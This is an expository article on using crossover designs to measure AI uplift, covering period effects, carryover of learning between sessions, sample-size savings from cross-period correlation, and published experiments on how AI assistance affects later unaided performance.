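# Crossover and within-subject designs in AI assistance experiments, and the carryover of knowledge between sessions

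## What is a crossover design, and when was it meant to be used?

An AI assistance experiment measures how much access to an AI system improves people's average performance on a task, which researchers call uplift. A crossover design is one way to measure it. Every participant does the task both with and without the AI, in an order the researchers choose at random. Education researchers had used an early form of the design by 1916, and medical researchers use it to compare drugs.

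For example, researchers might recruit 40 people who have never set up a computer network and give them an afternoon to get one running from a written specification. An examiner marks each network out of 100. The researchers want to know how many marks an AI system adds, and they could arrange the work in three ways.

| Arrangement | First session | Second session | What the researchers compare |
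|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 20 people with AI, 20 without | None | One group's marks with the other group's |
| Same order for everyone | All 40 without AI | All 40 with AI | Each person's second mark with their first |
| Two random orders | 20 people with AI, 20 without | The two groups swap | Each person's mark with AI and their mark without it |

In a parallel-group design, researchers randomly assign each person to only one condition. This is the usual design in AI assistance experiments. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies of large language models, and 15 of those studies were randomised trials with at least two arms, one with access to the model and one without. Most were not large (the median had 110 participants), and the right participants can be expensive. One interviewee had recruited law students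 because practising lawyers cost too much. This makes it appealing to measure each person twice, which can reduce the number of people a study needs.

The experiment is a within-subject design because all 40 novices go through both conditions, in whatever order. The session without the AI is called the unaided session, but the novices may still have web search, manuals and other ordinary tools. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit their control groups to a basic internet search while others give them human experts to consult. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what help the control group had.

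If every participant follows the same order, practice distorts the measured uplift from the AI. Suppose that in a first session novices average 50 marks unaided and 60 with the AI, so the true uplift is 10. Suppose also that anyone who sets up a second network gains 6 marks from practice, whatever happened the first time. If all 40 novices work unaided first, they average 50 and then 66, and the researchers overestimate the uplift as 16. If all 40 start with the AI, they average 60 and then 56, and the researchers underestimate it as 4.

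A session's period is its position in time, first or second. The 6-mark gain is a period effect, meaning a change between periods that is the same whatever came before. Practice raises marks and fatigue lowers them, and randomly assigning people to the two orders keeps both from biasing the comparison. People who start with the AI average 60 with it and then 56 without it, while those who start unaided average 50 and then 66 with the AI. Across both groups, the AI marks average 63 and the unaided marks 53. The practice gain raises both averages equally, so the difference is again 10. Counterbalancing means arranging the orders so that each condition occurs equally often in each period. The 10-mark difference, which uses both sessions, is called the pooled estimate.

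Taken alone, the first session of a crossover design is a complete parallel-group trial, as Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024) point out in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for people who combine the results of medical trials. Researchers who distrust the second session can use the estimate from the first (here 60 minus 50), but doing so discards more than half of the information in the study.

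The invented marks did not include carryover, the effect of an earlier session's condition on performance in a later session. For example, a novice who uses the AI in the first session may learn a command for finding faults, then type it from memory in the second session without the AI. Carryover differs from a period effect because it depends on which condition the person had first.

Period effects and carryover are easy to confuse when participants learn during a study. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for trials that switch whole hospitals or schools between treatments, lists "order and learning effects" as examples of period effects. That is right for whatever everyone learns from a second attempt. But if having the AI makes the novices learn more or less, the difference occurs only in those who had the AI first.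 That difference is carryover, and counterbalancing is not guaranteed to cancel it.

Carryover also differs from interference, a concern in parallel-group studies and one of the nine challenges that Paskov and colleagues drew from their interviews. Interference occurs when participants pass tips to one another or someone in the control group quietly uses a chatbot. Carryover occurs within one person, from one condition to the next. It is not among the nine challenges, presumably because it cannot occur in a study that tests each person under only one condition.

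The standard medical remedy for carryover is a washout, a gap between sessions meant to let the effect of the first condition disappear. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), the reporting guideline for crossover trials, recommends a washout long enough that nothing from the first treatment affects the second measurement. It also warns that the word "crossover" is used loosely. In one review of trial records, 17 of the 72 trials labelled "crossover assignment" had not randomised participants to an order of treatments; participants had simply changed treatment during the trial.

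### The conditions clinical trialists set

Crossover trials are a minority of randomised trials in medicine. They made up 22% of the randomised trials that PubMed indexed in December 2000 and 8.7% of those from December 2012. *Cross-over trials*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, gives a good example of a trial that suits the design. Twelve patients with angina took the drug pronethalol for one period and a placebo for another, and researchers counted their attacks. On placebo, one patient had 323 attacks and another had 2. An analysis that treats the drug and placebo counts as coming from unrelated groups finds no clear difference (P = 0.4, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap of that size). But comparing each patient's two counts shows that eleven of the twelve had more attacks on placebo, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about six times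 in a thousand.

The comparison makes sense only because angina comes back. After a patient stops taking the drug, the attacks have to return to roughly their old rate. Otherwise the patient starts the second period in a different condition from the first.

Drug regulators put this into a statistical guideline, ICH E9, which Europe and the United States share. The European edition, the European Medicines Agency's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), came into operation in September of that year. In the American edition, the FDA, the US drug regulator, calls carryover the chief difficulty with crossover trials and advises companies to avoid it by choosing carefully where they use the design. The disease should be chronic and stable, the drug should reach its full effect within the treatment period, and the washout should last long enough for that effect to reverse completely.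 Companies should establish from earlier data, before the trial begins, that these conditions are likely to hold.

That last requirement matters most. As Dwan and colleagues explain, a trial with two treatments and two periods has too little power to detect carryover and no way to adjust for it, so researchers must assume that carryover is negligible and give a reason. Pharmacology often provides a good one. In one trial that Dwan and colleagues cite as an example of good reporting, the researchers justified a two-week washout by explaining that it covered at least five half-lives of either drug. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, so about 3% remains after five. The FDA considers crossover designs generally satisfactory for comparing two formulations of the same medicine in healthy volunteers. For these trials, it suggests showing directly that no drug is detectable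 at the start of each period.

Higgins and colleagues give asthma, rheumatoid arthritis and epilepsy as conditions where a crossover design works, and list four situations that rule it out. The condition may change by itself during the trial, by worsening, clearing up or running in cycles. The treatment may alter people permanently or for a long time, as a vaccine does, so its effects would still be present when the placebo was tested. The body may clear the drug very slowly. Or stopping the treatment may provoke a reaction of its own, so that the washout disturbs the second measurement. Crossover trials are common in Alzheimer's research, but one team reviewing treatments for the disease used only the first period of each crossover trial it included, because the condition changes over time.

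A cure rules out the design for the same reason a vaccine does, and fertility treatment is a difficult case. A woman who conceives in the first period cannot go on to the second, so the treatment's success removes her from the comparison. Dwan and colleagues count this among the less appropriate uses of the design, but report that it remains common and that some researchers defend it, arguing that statisticians can handle the pregnancies as if they were randomly missing data. Milder versions of the problem occur when people leave a trial because the first treatment went very well or very badly, which is partly why the FDA would generally restrict crossover trials to settings where few participants are likely to drop out.

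### A warning from education research

Clinical trialists start with treatments that wear off and list the exceptions. Education researchers, whose treatments are lessons, started with treatments whose effects persist. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and quasi-experimental designs for research*, listed twelve threats to the validity of an experiment, the twelfth being "multiple-treatment interference". They considered it likely whenever an experimenter applies several treatments to the same people, because "the effects of prior treatments are not usually erasable". On this view, a researcher needs a specific reason to assume that a treatment's effects will disappear completely.

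Campbell and Stanley placed this threat under external validity, the question of whether a result holds outside the experiment, whereas the regulators treat it as bias in the comparison itself. In one of their examples, Kerr studied music in industrial workplaces by comparing 56 days with music and 51 without, in random order. Campbell and Stanley thought the comparison itself was sound, but a silent day in a workplace that plays music on other days may not resemble one in a workplace that never plays any. They had a similar complaint about Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885, which involved learning many lists of nonsense syllables. They noted that many of his findings do not hold for people who learn a single list.

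The same complaint applies to the 40 novices. Twenty of them do their unaided session after an afternoon with the AI, but the researchers presumably want to know about people who never had it. Campbell and Stanley also recognized that if a treatment's effect carries over into the untreated periods, which they thought usually likely, the experiment may understate that effect.

The educators still saw a place for repeated measurement. They noted that researchers had used rotation designs, which put every group through every treatment in a different order, as early as 1916, and they judged these designs well worth using where better control was impossible. They also thought that many questions about teaching concern effects that last only while the cause is present. For example, a parent sitting in the classroom may change how readily pupils volunteer, but the effect probably ends when the parent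 goes home, so a teacher can alternate the two conditions over a series of lessons with little worry about carryover. The educators and the clinicians therefore agree that the design is safe when effects end with the treatment, but they differ over how often to expect that.

### Learning as a lasting effect

Researchers can end AI assistance more cleanly than a course of tablets, by closing the novices' accounts and collecting any saved conversations, but this doesn't remove what the novices have learned. Higgins and colleagues distinguish a treatment that itself lingers, such as a drug with a long half-life, from one whose effects persist after it has gone. Assistance that teaches people something is of the second kind, as are vaccines and treatments that cure a disease.

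On its face, learning resembles a cure more than a drug that leaves the body. Once a novice understands how to set up a network, no schedule of sessions can make her a novice again. In one respect, learning is a worse problem than pregnancy in a fertility trial. A pregnancy is easy to see and takes the woman out of the second period, whereas learning is partial and hard to observe, so the half-taught novice stays in the data and her second score counts as an ordinary unaided one.

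In another respect, carryover may be less of a problem than in a drug trial, because people also learn a good deal from working on a network without help, whereas a placebo isn't meant to teach anything. If aided and unaided sessions improve people's skills equally, the improvement is a period effect and counterbalancing removes it. It's also not obvious that people learn much from an assistant that does the work for them. Someone who spends the session pasting commands from a chat window may gain no skill, or may miss the practice that the unaided group got.

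Under the clinical rule, researchers should know before they start that the first treatment's effect will be gone by the time they measure the second. For an AI assistance experiment, they need to know what people keep from a session with the system that they would not have kept from one without it, and for how long.

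## How many participants does testing each person twice save?

If carryover does not bias the second session, a crossover usually needs at most half as many people as a parallel-group study to reach the same precision. The exact number depends on how consistently people perform from one session to the next.

Precision here refers to the variance of the estimated uplift, or how widely the estimate would vary if researchers reran the experiment many times with new participants. Suppose N people are split equally between the two orders, and σ is the standard deviation of their marks in any one session, which is roughly how far individual marks typically are from the average.

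In the first session, N/2 people have the AI and N/2 do not. An average of N/2 marks has a variance of σ² divided by N/2, or 2σ²/N. The first-period estimate is the difference between two such averages, and because they come from separate people, their variances add:

Variance of the first-period estimate = 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

An ordinary parallel-group study of N people has the same variance.

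The pooled estimate starts from each person's mark with the AI minus the same person's mark without it. If the two marks were unrelated, this difference would have a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ². But people who do well in one session tend to do well in the other, and the cross-period correlation, ρ, measures how closely the two marks agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly. Marks that rise and fall together have a less variable difference, with variance 2σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over N people gives:

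Variance of the pooled estimate = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

The second variance divided by the first is (1 − ρ)/2, so a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many participants as a parallel-group study for equal precision.

The fraction combines two savings. It divides by 2 because each person supplies two measurements, one per condition, while a parallel-group participant supplies one. It includes 1 − ρ because stable differences between people cancel. A novice who is good with computers might score 15 marks above average in both sessions, and subtracting one score from the other removes those 15 marks. In a parallel-group study, the extra marks stay in the data, and one group may get more such people by luck.

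Suppose the 40 novices' marks have a standard deviation of 20 and ρ is 0.5. The first session alone gives a standard error (the square root of the estimate's variance) of 6.3 marks. If the estimated uplift is 10 marks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the researchers cannot rule out that the AI makes no difference. Using both sessions cuts the standard error to 3.2 and narrows the interval to about 4 to 16.

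The table shows how many people each design needs to match a parallel-group study of 100 people who do one session each.

| Cross-period correlation (ρ) | Crossover | Parallel groups, two sessions each in the same condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 85 |

The last column is the fairer comparison when session time is the main expense, because both of its designs test everyone twice. It comes from *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (Guo and Deng, 2015), which derives the variances of several designs for website experiments at Microsoft. A high correlation between a person's two marks is an advantage in a crossover. If people stay in one condition and the AI helps equally in both sessions, it is a drawback, because the second mark adds little information. At a correlation of zero, the two designs need the same number of participants,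 so the crossover's whole benefit over testing each person once comes from the extra testing.

The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low. Measuring each person twice adds data but no new people, and with few people researchers can only roughly estimate the variance, so their tests must allow a wider margin of error. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, the bottom row should list about 17 people instead of 15.

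### Correlations in published experiments

Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, collected 35 crossover experiments in software engineering, with 930 participants in all. The average correlations between participants' results in the two sessions were only 0.2 to 0.3. Programmers differ a great deal in skill, so one would expect higher correlations, as the team did. They cite a typical value of 0.7 from studies that give people the same test twice. The collection isn't a representative sample, since members of the team had written most of the 15 papers it came from, but the correlations were no higher in the larger experiments.

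Political science experiments give a similar figure. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reviewed 33 papers and could recover the necessary data from eight, covering 30 outcomes. They report a standardised covariance, which is close to ρ when marks are about equally spread in the two sessions. The median was 0.27, and the middle 80% ran from 0.04 to 0.54. The highest value, 0.93, came from a comparison of only 12 people. These studies mostly measured opinions and judgements, so their agreement with the programming results may be a coincidence.

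The saving can still be large. Liu and Zhang reanalysed a survey experiment in which 453 Americans said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Using both answers cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033 points on a three-point scale. A parallel-group study would have needed about 2,100 people to get the same standard error.

At a more typical correlation of 0.25, a crossover replaces 100 people with about 38. Measuring everyone twice accounts for 50 of the 62 people saved. Only 12 come from using each person as their own control, which cancels differences between people and is the reason researchers often give for recommending the design.

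Kitchenham and colleagues treat low correlations between participants' two scores as a warning about the experiment. The student participants may have been too alike, the tasks too simple for skill to matter, or the training too brief for participants to use the methods well. Switching to parallel groups would fix none of these problems and would hide the low correlation that points to them. Even when the correlation is zero, a crossover needs only half as many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, it needs 32 people in each order, while a parallel-group study needs 64 in each group.

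Researchers have to guess ρ before they start, and their guesses vary widely. *Efficacy and Feasibility of OptraDam® Plus Versus Conventional Rubber Dams*, a crossover trial in which dental students fitted two kinds of rubber sheet that isolate a tooth, assumed a correlation of 0.20 and calculated that it needed 92 participants. *The effects of coherent breathing and blue light after an acute stress*, a workplace trial, assumed 0.85. With that value, the dental trial would have needed fewer than 20 participants by the same calculation.

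A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. Kitchenham and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments with a true correlation of 0.25. With 30 participants, most estimates fell between about −0.1 and 0.6, and 9% were negative. If a parallel-group study would need 100 people, a researcher who relied on such an estimate might plan a crossover study with anywhere from 20 to 55. The estimates began to stabilize only at about 60 participants, more than many crossover studies recruit in total. It is therefore safer to plan for a low correlation, such as 0.2.

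### Correlations when one session has AI

Figures from AI assistance experiments are scarce. *Multimodal interactive assistance for inclusive collection of patient-reported outcome measures*, a crossover trial of an AI system that helps rehabilitation patients fill in health questionnaires, had no earlier studies to plan from. Its researchers aimed for 100 patients and calculated that they could detect an effect of 0.283 standard deviations. That figure is consistent with using the standard deviation of the differences between each patient's two results. This standard deviation equals the ordinary one only if ρ is 0.5, about twice the typical value in software engineering.

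Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had 111 people play the end of a game of Othello with a chat assistant, then two more endgames alone. Among the 97 who finished every game, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). With that correlation, a crossover would need 65 people and 130 sessions, where testing each person once would need 100 of each.

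The likely reason is that the two scores measured different things. The researchers gave the assistant the best move each turn, and it told anyone who asked. People who asked for moves more often scored higher with the assistant and lower afterwards. Scores with the assistant therefore partly reflected how readily people asked for the answer, while later scores depended on understanding the game.

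This experiment is probably an extreme case. Everyone had the AI first, so some of the negative correlation may be carryover, because people who asked for moves may have learned less. The researchers also excluded skilled players, and their measures of initial skill barely predicted results even in a separate group of 100 people who never had the AI, so there may have been few stable differences between people to cancel. Still, the problem could arise with any assistant that does most of the task, and the correlation between two unaided sessions is a poor guide to the correlation between an aided session and an unaided one.

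An assistant can also reduce the saving by making people's results more alike. Suppose the novices' marks have a standard deviation of 20 without the AI but only 10 with it. An able novice's advantage is then smaller in the aided session, so subtracting one session's mark from the other no longer removes it fully. If ρ stays at 0.5, a crossover needs 30 people for every 100 in a parallel-group study, compared with 25 when the spreads are equal.

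### When a second session makes the estimate less precise

The simple formula assumes that marks are equally spread out in both sessions. Liu and Zhang drop this assumption. Let r be the variance of second-session marks divided by the variance of first-session marks, and let g be the covariance between the sessions divided by the first-session variance. (Both combine the two orders, and g equals ρ when the sessions are equally variable.) The variance of the pooled estimate is then (1 + r − 2g)/4 times that of the first-period estimate. Pooling improves precision when this is below 1, which means:

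g > (r − 3)/2

If the two sessions are equally variable, r is 1 and the condition becomes g > −1, which fails only if the correlation is perfectly negative. If the second session is less variable than the first, pooling always helps. With no correlation, pooling helps as long as the second session's variance is less than three times the first's (a standard deviation about 1.7 times as large). With a correlation of −0.31, as in the Othello study, g would be −0.31√r and the limit would fall to about 2.1 times the first session's variance.

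Pooling fails when the second session is very noisy and the correlation is too weak to make up for it. This could happen if some of the novices lost interest during the second afternoon while others finished the whole network. It seems to be rare. In Liu and Zhang's review, excluding three comparisons with very small groups, the variance ratios lay between 0.69 and 1.21, and pooling was more precise for every outcome.

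The failure also depends on giving the two sessions equal weight. Guo and Deng use a method that gives the noisier session less weight. Suppose the second session's standard deviation is twice the first's and the correlation between sessions is zero. Compared with using the first session alone, simple pooling then raises the variance of the estimate by 25%, while weighted pooling lowers it by 20%. In a small study, though, researchers would have to estimate the weights from few people.

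### What reduces the saving

The table shows the number of people, but each person in a crossover does two sessions. At a correlation of 0.25, 38 people do about 75 sessions, compared with 100 in the parallel-group study. If the main cost is finding suitable participants, as with practising lawyers, the crossover saves more than 60%. If the main cost is participants' and examiners' time, it saves only a quarter, and with a negative correlation it would cost more than the parallel-group study.

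Some participants also leave between sessions. Someone who completes only one session provides no difference to analyse, so a crossover that needs 25 complete pairs must recruit about 32 people if a fifth will drop out. *Seizure adequacy and safety of remimazolam in electroconvulsive therapy*, a trial of two anaesthetics, needed 42 patients with six treatment sessions each and planned for 54 to cover an expected 20% loss from dropout and incomplete pairs.

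Recruiting more people restores the lost precision but does not make the remaining group representative. Guo and Deng note that people who rarely visit a website are more likely to be missing from one period, so analyzing only complete pairs would overrepresent heavy users. They keep the incomplete records and account for the missing periods in the calculation. In the network experiment, the novices who found the first afternoon hardest might skip the second, but an estimate from the first period alone would still include them.

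The choice of tasks affects ρ. Researchers can rarely set the same task twice, because participants would remember the solution. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), students did one programming task with an AI assistant and a different one without it. But a person who is good at one task may be less good at the other. Suppose 40% of the variance in the novices' marks comes from general ability, 20% from skill at the particular task, and the rest from chance. If participants repeated the same task, ρ would be 0.6, because both general ability and task-specific skill would affect both marks. With different tasks, they share only general ability, so ρ falls to 0.4. The crossover then needs 30 people for every 100 in a parallel-group study, compared with 20 if the task were repeated.

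## What does a person carry from an AI-assisted session into the next one?

A crossover gives these savings without bias only if both kinds of first session prepare people about equally well for the second. What a person carries over from a session with an AI system can help or hinder later work. The examples in the table come from the novices who set up a computer network. Researchers have measured few of the durations in the last column, so most of them are guesses.

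| What carries over | Example | Effect on later unaided performance | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the task | Which network addresses to use | Raises it | Days or weeks, as people forget |
| Methods and strategies | Testing each connection before adding the next | Raises it | Weeks, or longer with practice |
| Saved material | A copy of a working configuration file | Raises it | Until someone removes it |
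| Skill at using the AI | Pasting in the whole error message | Little or none | Until the system changes |
| Reliance on the AI | Giving up at the first error | Lowers it | Minutes at least |
| Disappointment or changed expectations | Finding the second afternoon slow and dull | Lowers it, if it has any effect | Perhaps hours |

Skill at using the AI helps mainly in later sessions with the AI, so it isn't a problem in the simplest crossover, where each person has only one such session. It matters more in studies that give people the AI several times.

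Saved material is the easiest kind of carryover to deal with because researchers can take it away, but they also have to watch people closely. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use AI in a study session and then tested everyone without it, with two supervisors in each room. Students who had just had access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the test, by about 6 percentage points according to the supervisors and 10 according to the students. The researchers estimate that rule-breaking accounts for roughly a fifth of the AI group's advantage on that test. When the students came back a week later, nobody broke the rules.

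### The unaided session teaches too

People also pick up facts and methods when they work without AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students without AI answered 31% of the questions correctly before the study session and 56% afterwards, a gain of about one standard deviation. Access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. In the experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase when AI help was available, and even those who never asked for help improved.

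Any learning that both kinds of first session produce equally is a period effect, so it cancels out. Bias comes from the carryover gap (δ), the average carryover from an unaided first session minus the average carryover from an AI-assisted one. The gap is positive if people learn more by working alone.

To measure this gap, researchers need to randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then give everyone the same unaided test. The control group's average score minus the AI group's average estimates the gap. The drop in people's scores when the AI is taken away doesn't measure it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people systematically performed better with the AI than they did afterwards without it, but losing the help would lower their scores even if the AI were an excellent teacher.

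These experiments give an imperfect estimate for a crossover because they test both groups unaided, whereas people who start a crossover unaided have the AI in their second session. What they taught themselves may help them less there, because the assistant could have supplied it anyway. If so, the experiments overstate how much unaided practice helps in a crossover's second session.

### Experiments in which the AI group did worse

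In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two exercises with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone was told to finish as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The two groups differed most on debugging questions, and the screen recordings suggest this was because people without the AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. A novice whose assistant had found every fault in the first network would probably be at a similar disadvantage with the second.

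In two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people whom Shen and Tamkin had told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a different recruitment platform and checked the recordings. Hidden AI use makes the two groups' first sessions more alike, so it would tend to obscure any difference in carryover between them.

Schoolchildren have shown a smaller loss. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students first practised with plain GPT-4, a tutoring version of GPT-4, or only their notes and textbook, and then took an exam without any resources.

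Practice grades were 48% higher with plain GPT-4 and 127% higher with the tutor, which gave hints and withheld direct answers. On the exam, students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the control group, which had never had AI. The tutor group did about as well as the control group. Contractor and Reyes convert these exam results to −0.19 and −0.01 standard deviations. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the size of the deficit depended on how the researchers had set it up.

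Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three short experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, and a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group solved 74%.

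Part of that difference may be an artefact. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could reach three by asking the AI. The second experiment screened people with a short pretest before anyone had help, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. The third used reading comprehension, also with a pretest, and the figures were 76% against 89% (0.42 standard deviations). The second experiment deserves the most weight because it was by far the largest and fixed the main flaw of the first.

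All these tests came within minutes of the AI-assisted work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such experiments, includes one with a much longer delay. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

### Experiments in which the AI group did better or about the same

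Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a five-question test immediately afterwards, the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group (0.28 standard deviations). About a week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead on a ten-question test (0.21 standard deviations), although chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

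These averages include the about 30% of students who had access to the AI but didn't use it. For students who used it, the researchers estimated an immediate effect of 0.41 standard deviations. That is probably the more relevant figure for an uplift study in which almost everyone uses the assistant.

Asking participants how much they learned would not have revealed any of this. The two groups rated their own knowledge about equally, and students in the control group guessed that AI would have raised their scores by 25 points.

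Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that tested students without AI after they had studied with or without it. Students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The experiments included only students, so this average leaves out Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Liu and colleagues' online participants. Several of the larger gains came from a week or more of teaching. In one experiment, dental students who trained for a week with videos and ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than those who used the videos alone.

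Single sessions are closer to what happens in a crossover, and there the results are often near zero. Three of the 14 experiments are especially relevant:

- Bassner and colleagues gave programming students a 90-minute Java exercise. Those with ChatGPT did better on the exercise but no better on a later test without it (−0.01, with 275 students across three groups).
- Franco and colleagues had 572 students study Esperanto for about 35 minutes. Unrestricted ChatGPT made almost no difference to their exam scores (+0.04), and neither did ChatGPT with advice on how to learn from it (−0.12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero).
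- Fischer and colleagues had 334 students read economics texts. An AI tutor available throughout raised exam scores by 0.34, while one that became available only after ten minutes of reading alone had a smaller and uncertain effect (+0.13).

Fan's review also includes an essay-writing experiment by Yizhou Fan and colleagues with 117 people. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. A large uplift can coexist with a small carryover gap. In another of the 14 experiments, Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught 69 children to program over ten sessions. The children with AI did 1.67 standard deviations better than those without it while they had it, but the two groups scored almost the same on an unaided test straight afterwards.

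KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a more striking gain from a small experiment, in which students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from attending class. But that experiment addressed a different question, because it compared a tutor with a lesson, and an unaided session in an uplift study is usually neither.

The next table converts the main results to the novices' 100-mark scale, assuming a standard deviation of 20 marks. The conversion is rough because a quiz doesn't measure the same thing as a working network.

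| Experiment | People tested | Delay before the unaided test | AI group minus control group (standard deviations) | Equivalent in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | None | −0.74 | −15 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | None | −0.42 | −8 |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 585 | None | −0.20 | −4 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | 839 in three groups | Same session | −0.19 | −4 |
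| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | 839 in three groups | Same session | −0.01 | 0 |
| Contractor and Reyes, first test | 211 | None | +0.28 | +6 |
| Contractor and Reyes, second test | 205 | One week | +0.21 | +4 |

Most of these differences are smaller than the AI's true uplift of 10 marks in the invented example, but they are too large for researchers to ignore.

### What decides the sign

The most popular explanation is that people learn when they ask an AI to explain things rather than do the work for them. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their AI users and grouped them by how they used the assistant. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more, about the same as people without AI. Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern. Students who had the AI write for them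 submitted much better essays in the first session but had no advantage a week later, though there were only seven such students.

People chose these ways of working for themselves, however, and different kinds of people may choose differently. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much this could matter. Participants who had the assistant and reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. An assistant they ignored can hardly have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. (The groups had looked alike on the pretest, but it consisted of three easy problems.)

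Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool, for example with a tutoring prompt or written guidance. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering people towards learning raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Fan points out that researchers in such experiments control only the tool or the instructions, so people can still read hints passively or check a complete answer carefully.

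The purpose of the session probably also matters. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded them for correct test answers. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish quickly and paid everyone the same. An uplift study is usually more like Shen and Tamkin's, because participants are trying to get the network running and have no particular reason to understand it. The AI group is therefore more likely to learn less, which would make the carryover gap positive.

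An assistant may also help people learn more when a task is so hard that they would otherwise get stuck early and never see its later stages. Shen and Tamkin cut their exercises from five to two partly because AI users would otherwise have seen more of the material. In their last pilot, 90% of the AI group finished both exercises, compared with 60% of the unaided group, yet the AI group still scored far lower on the quiz. But that pilot had 20 people, all of whom already knew Python. Complete beginners may learn very little from an afternoon of failing to connect two computers.

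Prior experience also seems to matter, in ways that are hard to predict. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, by Cruces and colleagues, adults with less education kept some of their gains. Researchers planning a crossover can't safely assume that the gap will have the same sign as in a study of different people doing a different task.

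### Effort and expectations

People may also do worse after losing access to an AI because they try less hard. Liu and colleagues let participants skip any problem and used skips to measure persistence. In the first fractions experiment, people who had just lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the reading experiment, the figures were 8% and 1%. In the second fractions experiment, they were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

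The researchers suggest two reasons. People who have been getting answers in seconds may start to find ordinary work unusually slow, and people who haven't worked through difficult problems alone may not learn that they can. Both are plausible, but missed practice could explain much of the drop in correct answers, because the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, with the solution on screen after every mistake.

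Participants also had nothing to lose by skipping, because their pay did not depend on correct answers and the instructions said there was no penalty for wrong ones. Novices whose pay depended on a working network would have more reason to persist. No one knows how long the effect lasts either, because Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI. If it fades within an hour, a crossover with sessions on different days would avoid it, but one with both sessions in a single afternoon might not.

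In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how people feel when they go back to working alone after using AI. They ran four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks such as writing emails and performance reviews. According to Fortune (2025), some people used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second without it, while others did both alone. In a summary reposted by Low (2025), the researchers report that people's intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20% when they moved from the AI to a different, unaided task.

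That doesn't show that they did the second task badly. Shen and Tamkin describe a performance improvement that didn't persist, rather than a decline. Boredom might matter more during a long afternoon of dealing with network faults than while writing a short email, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

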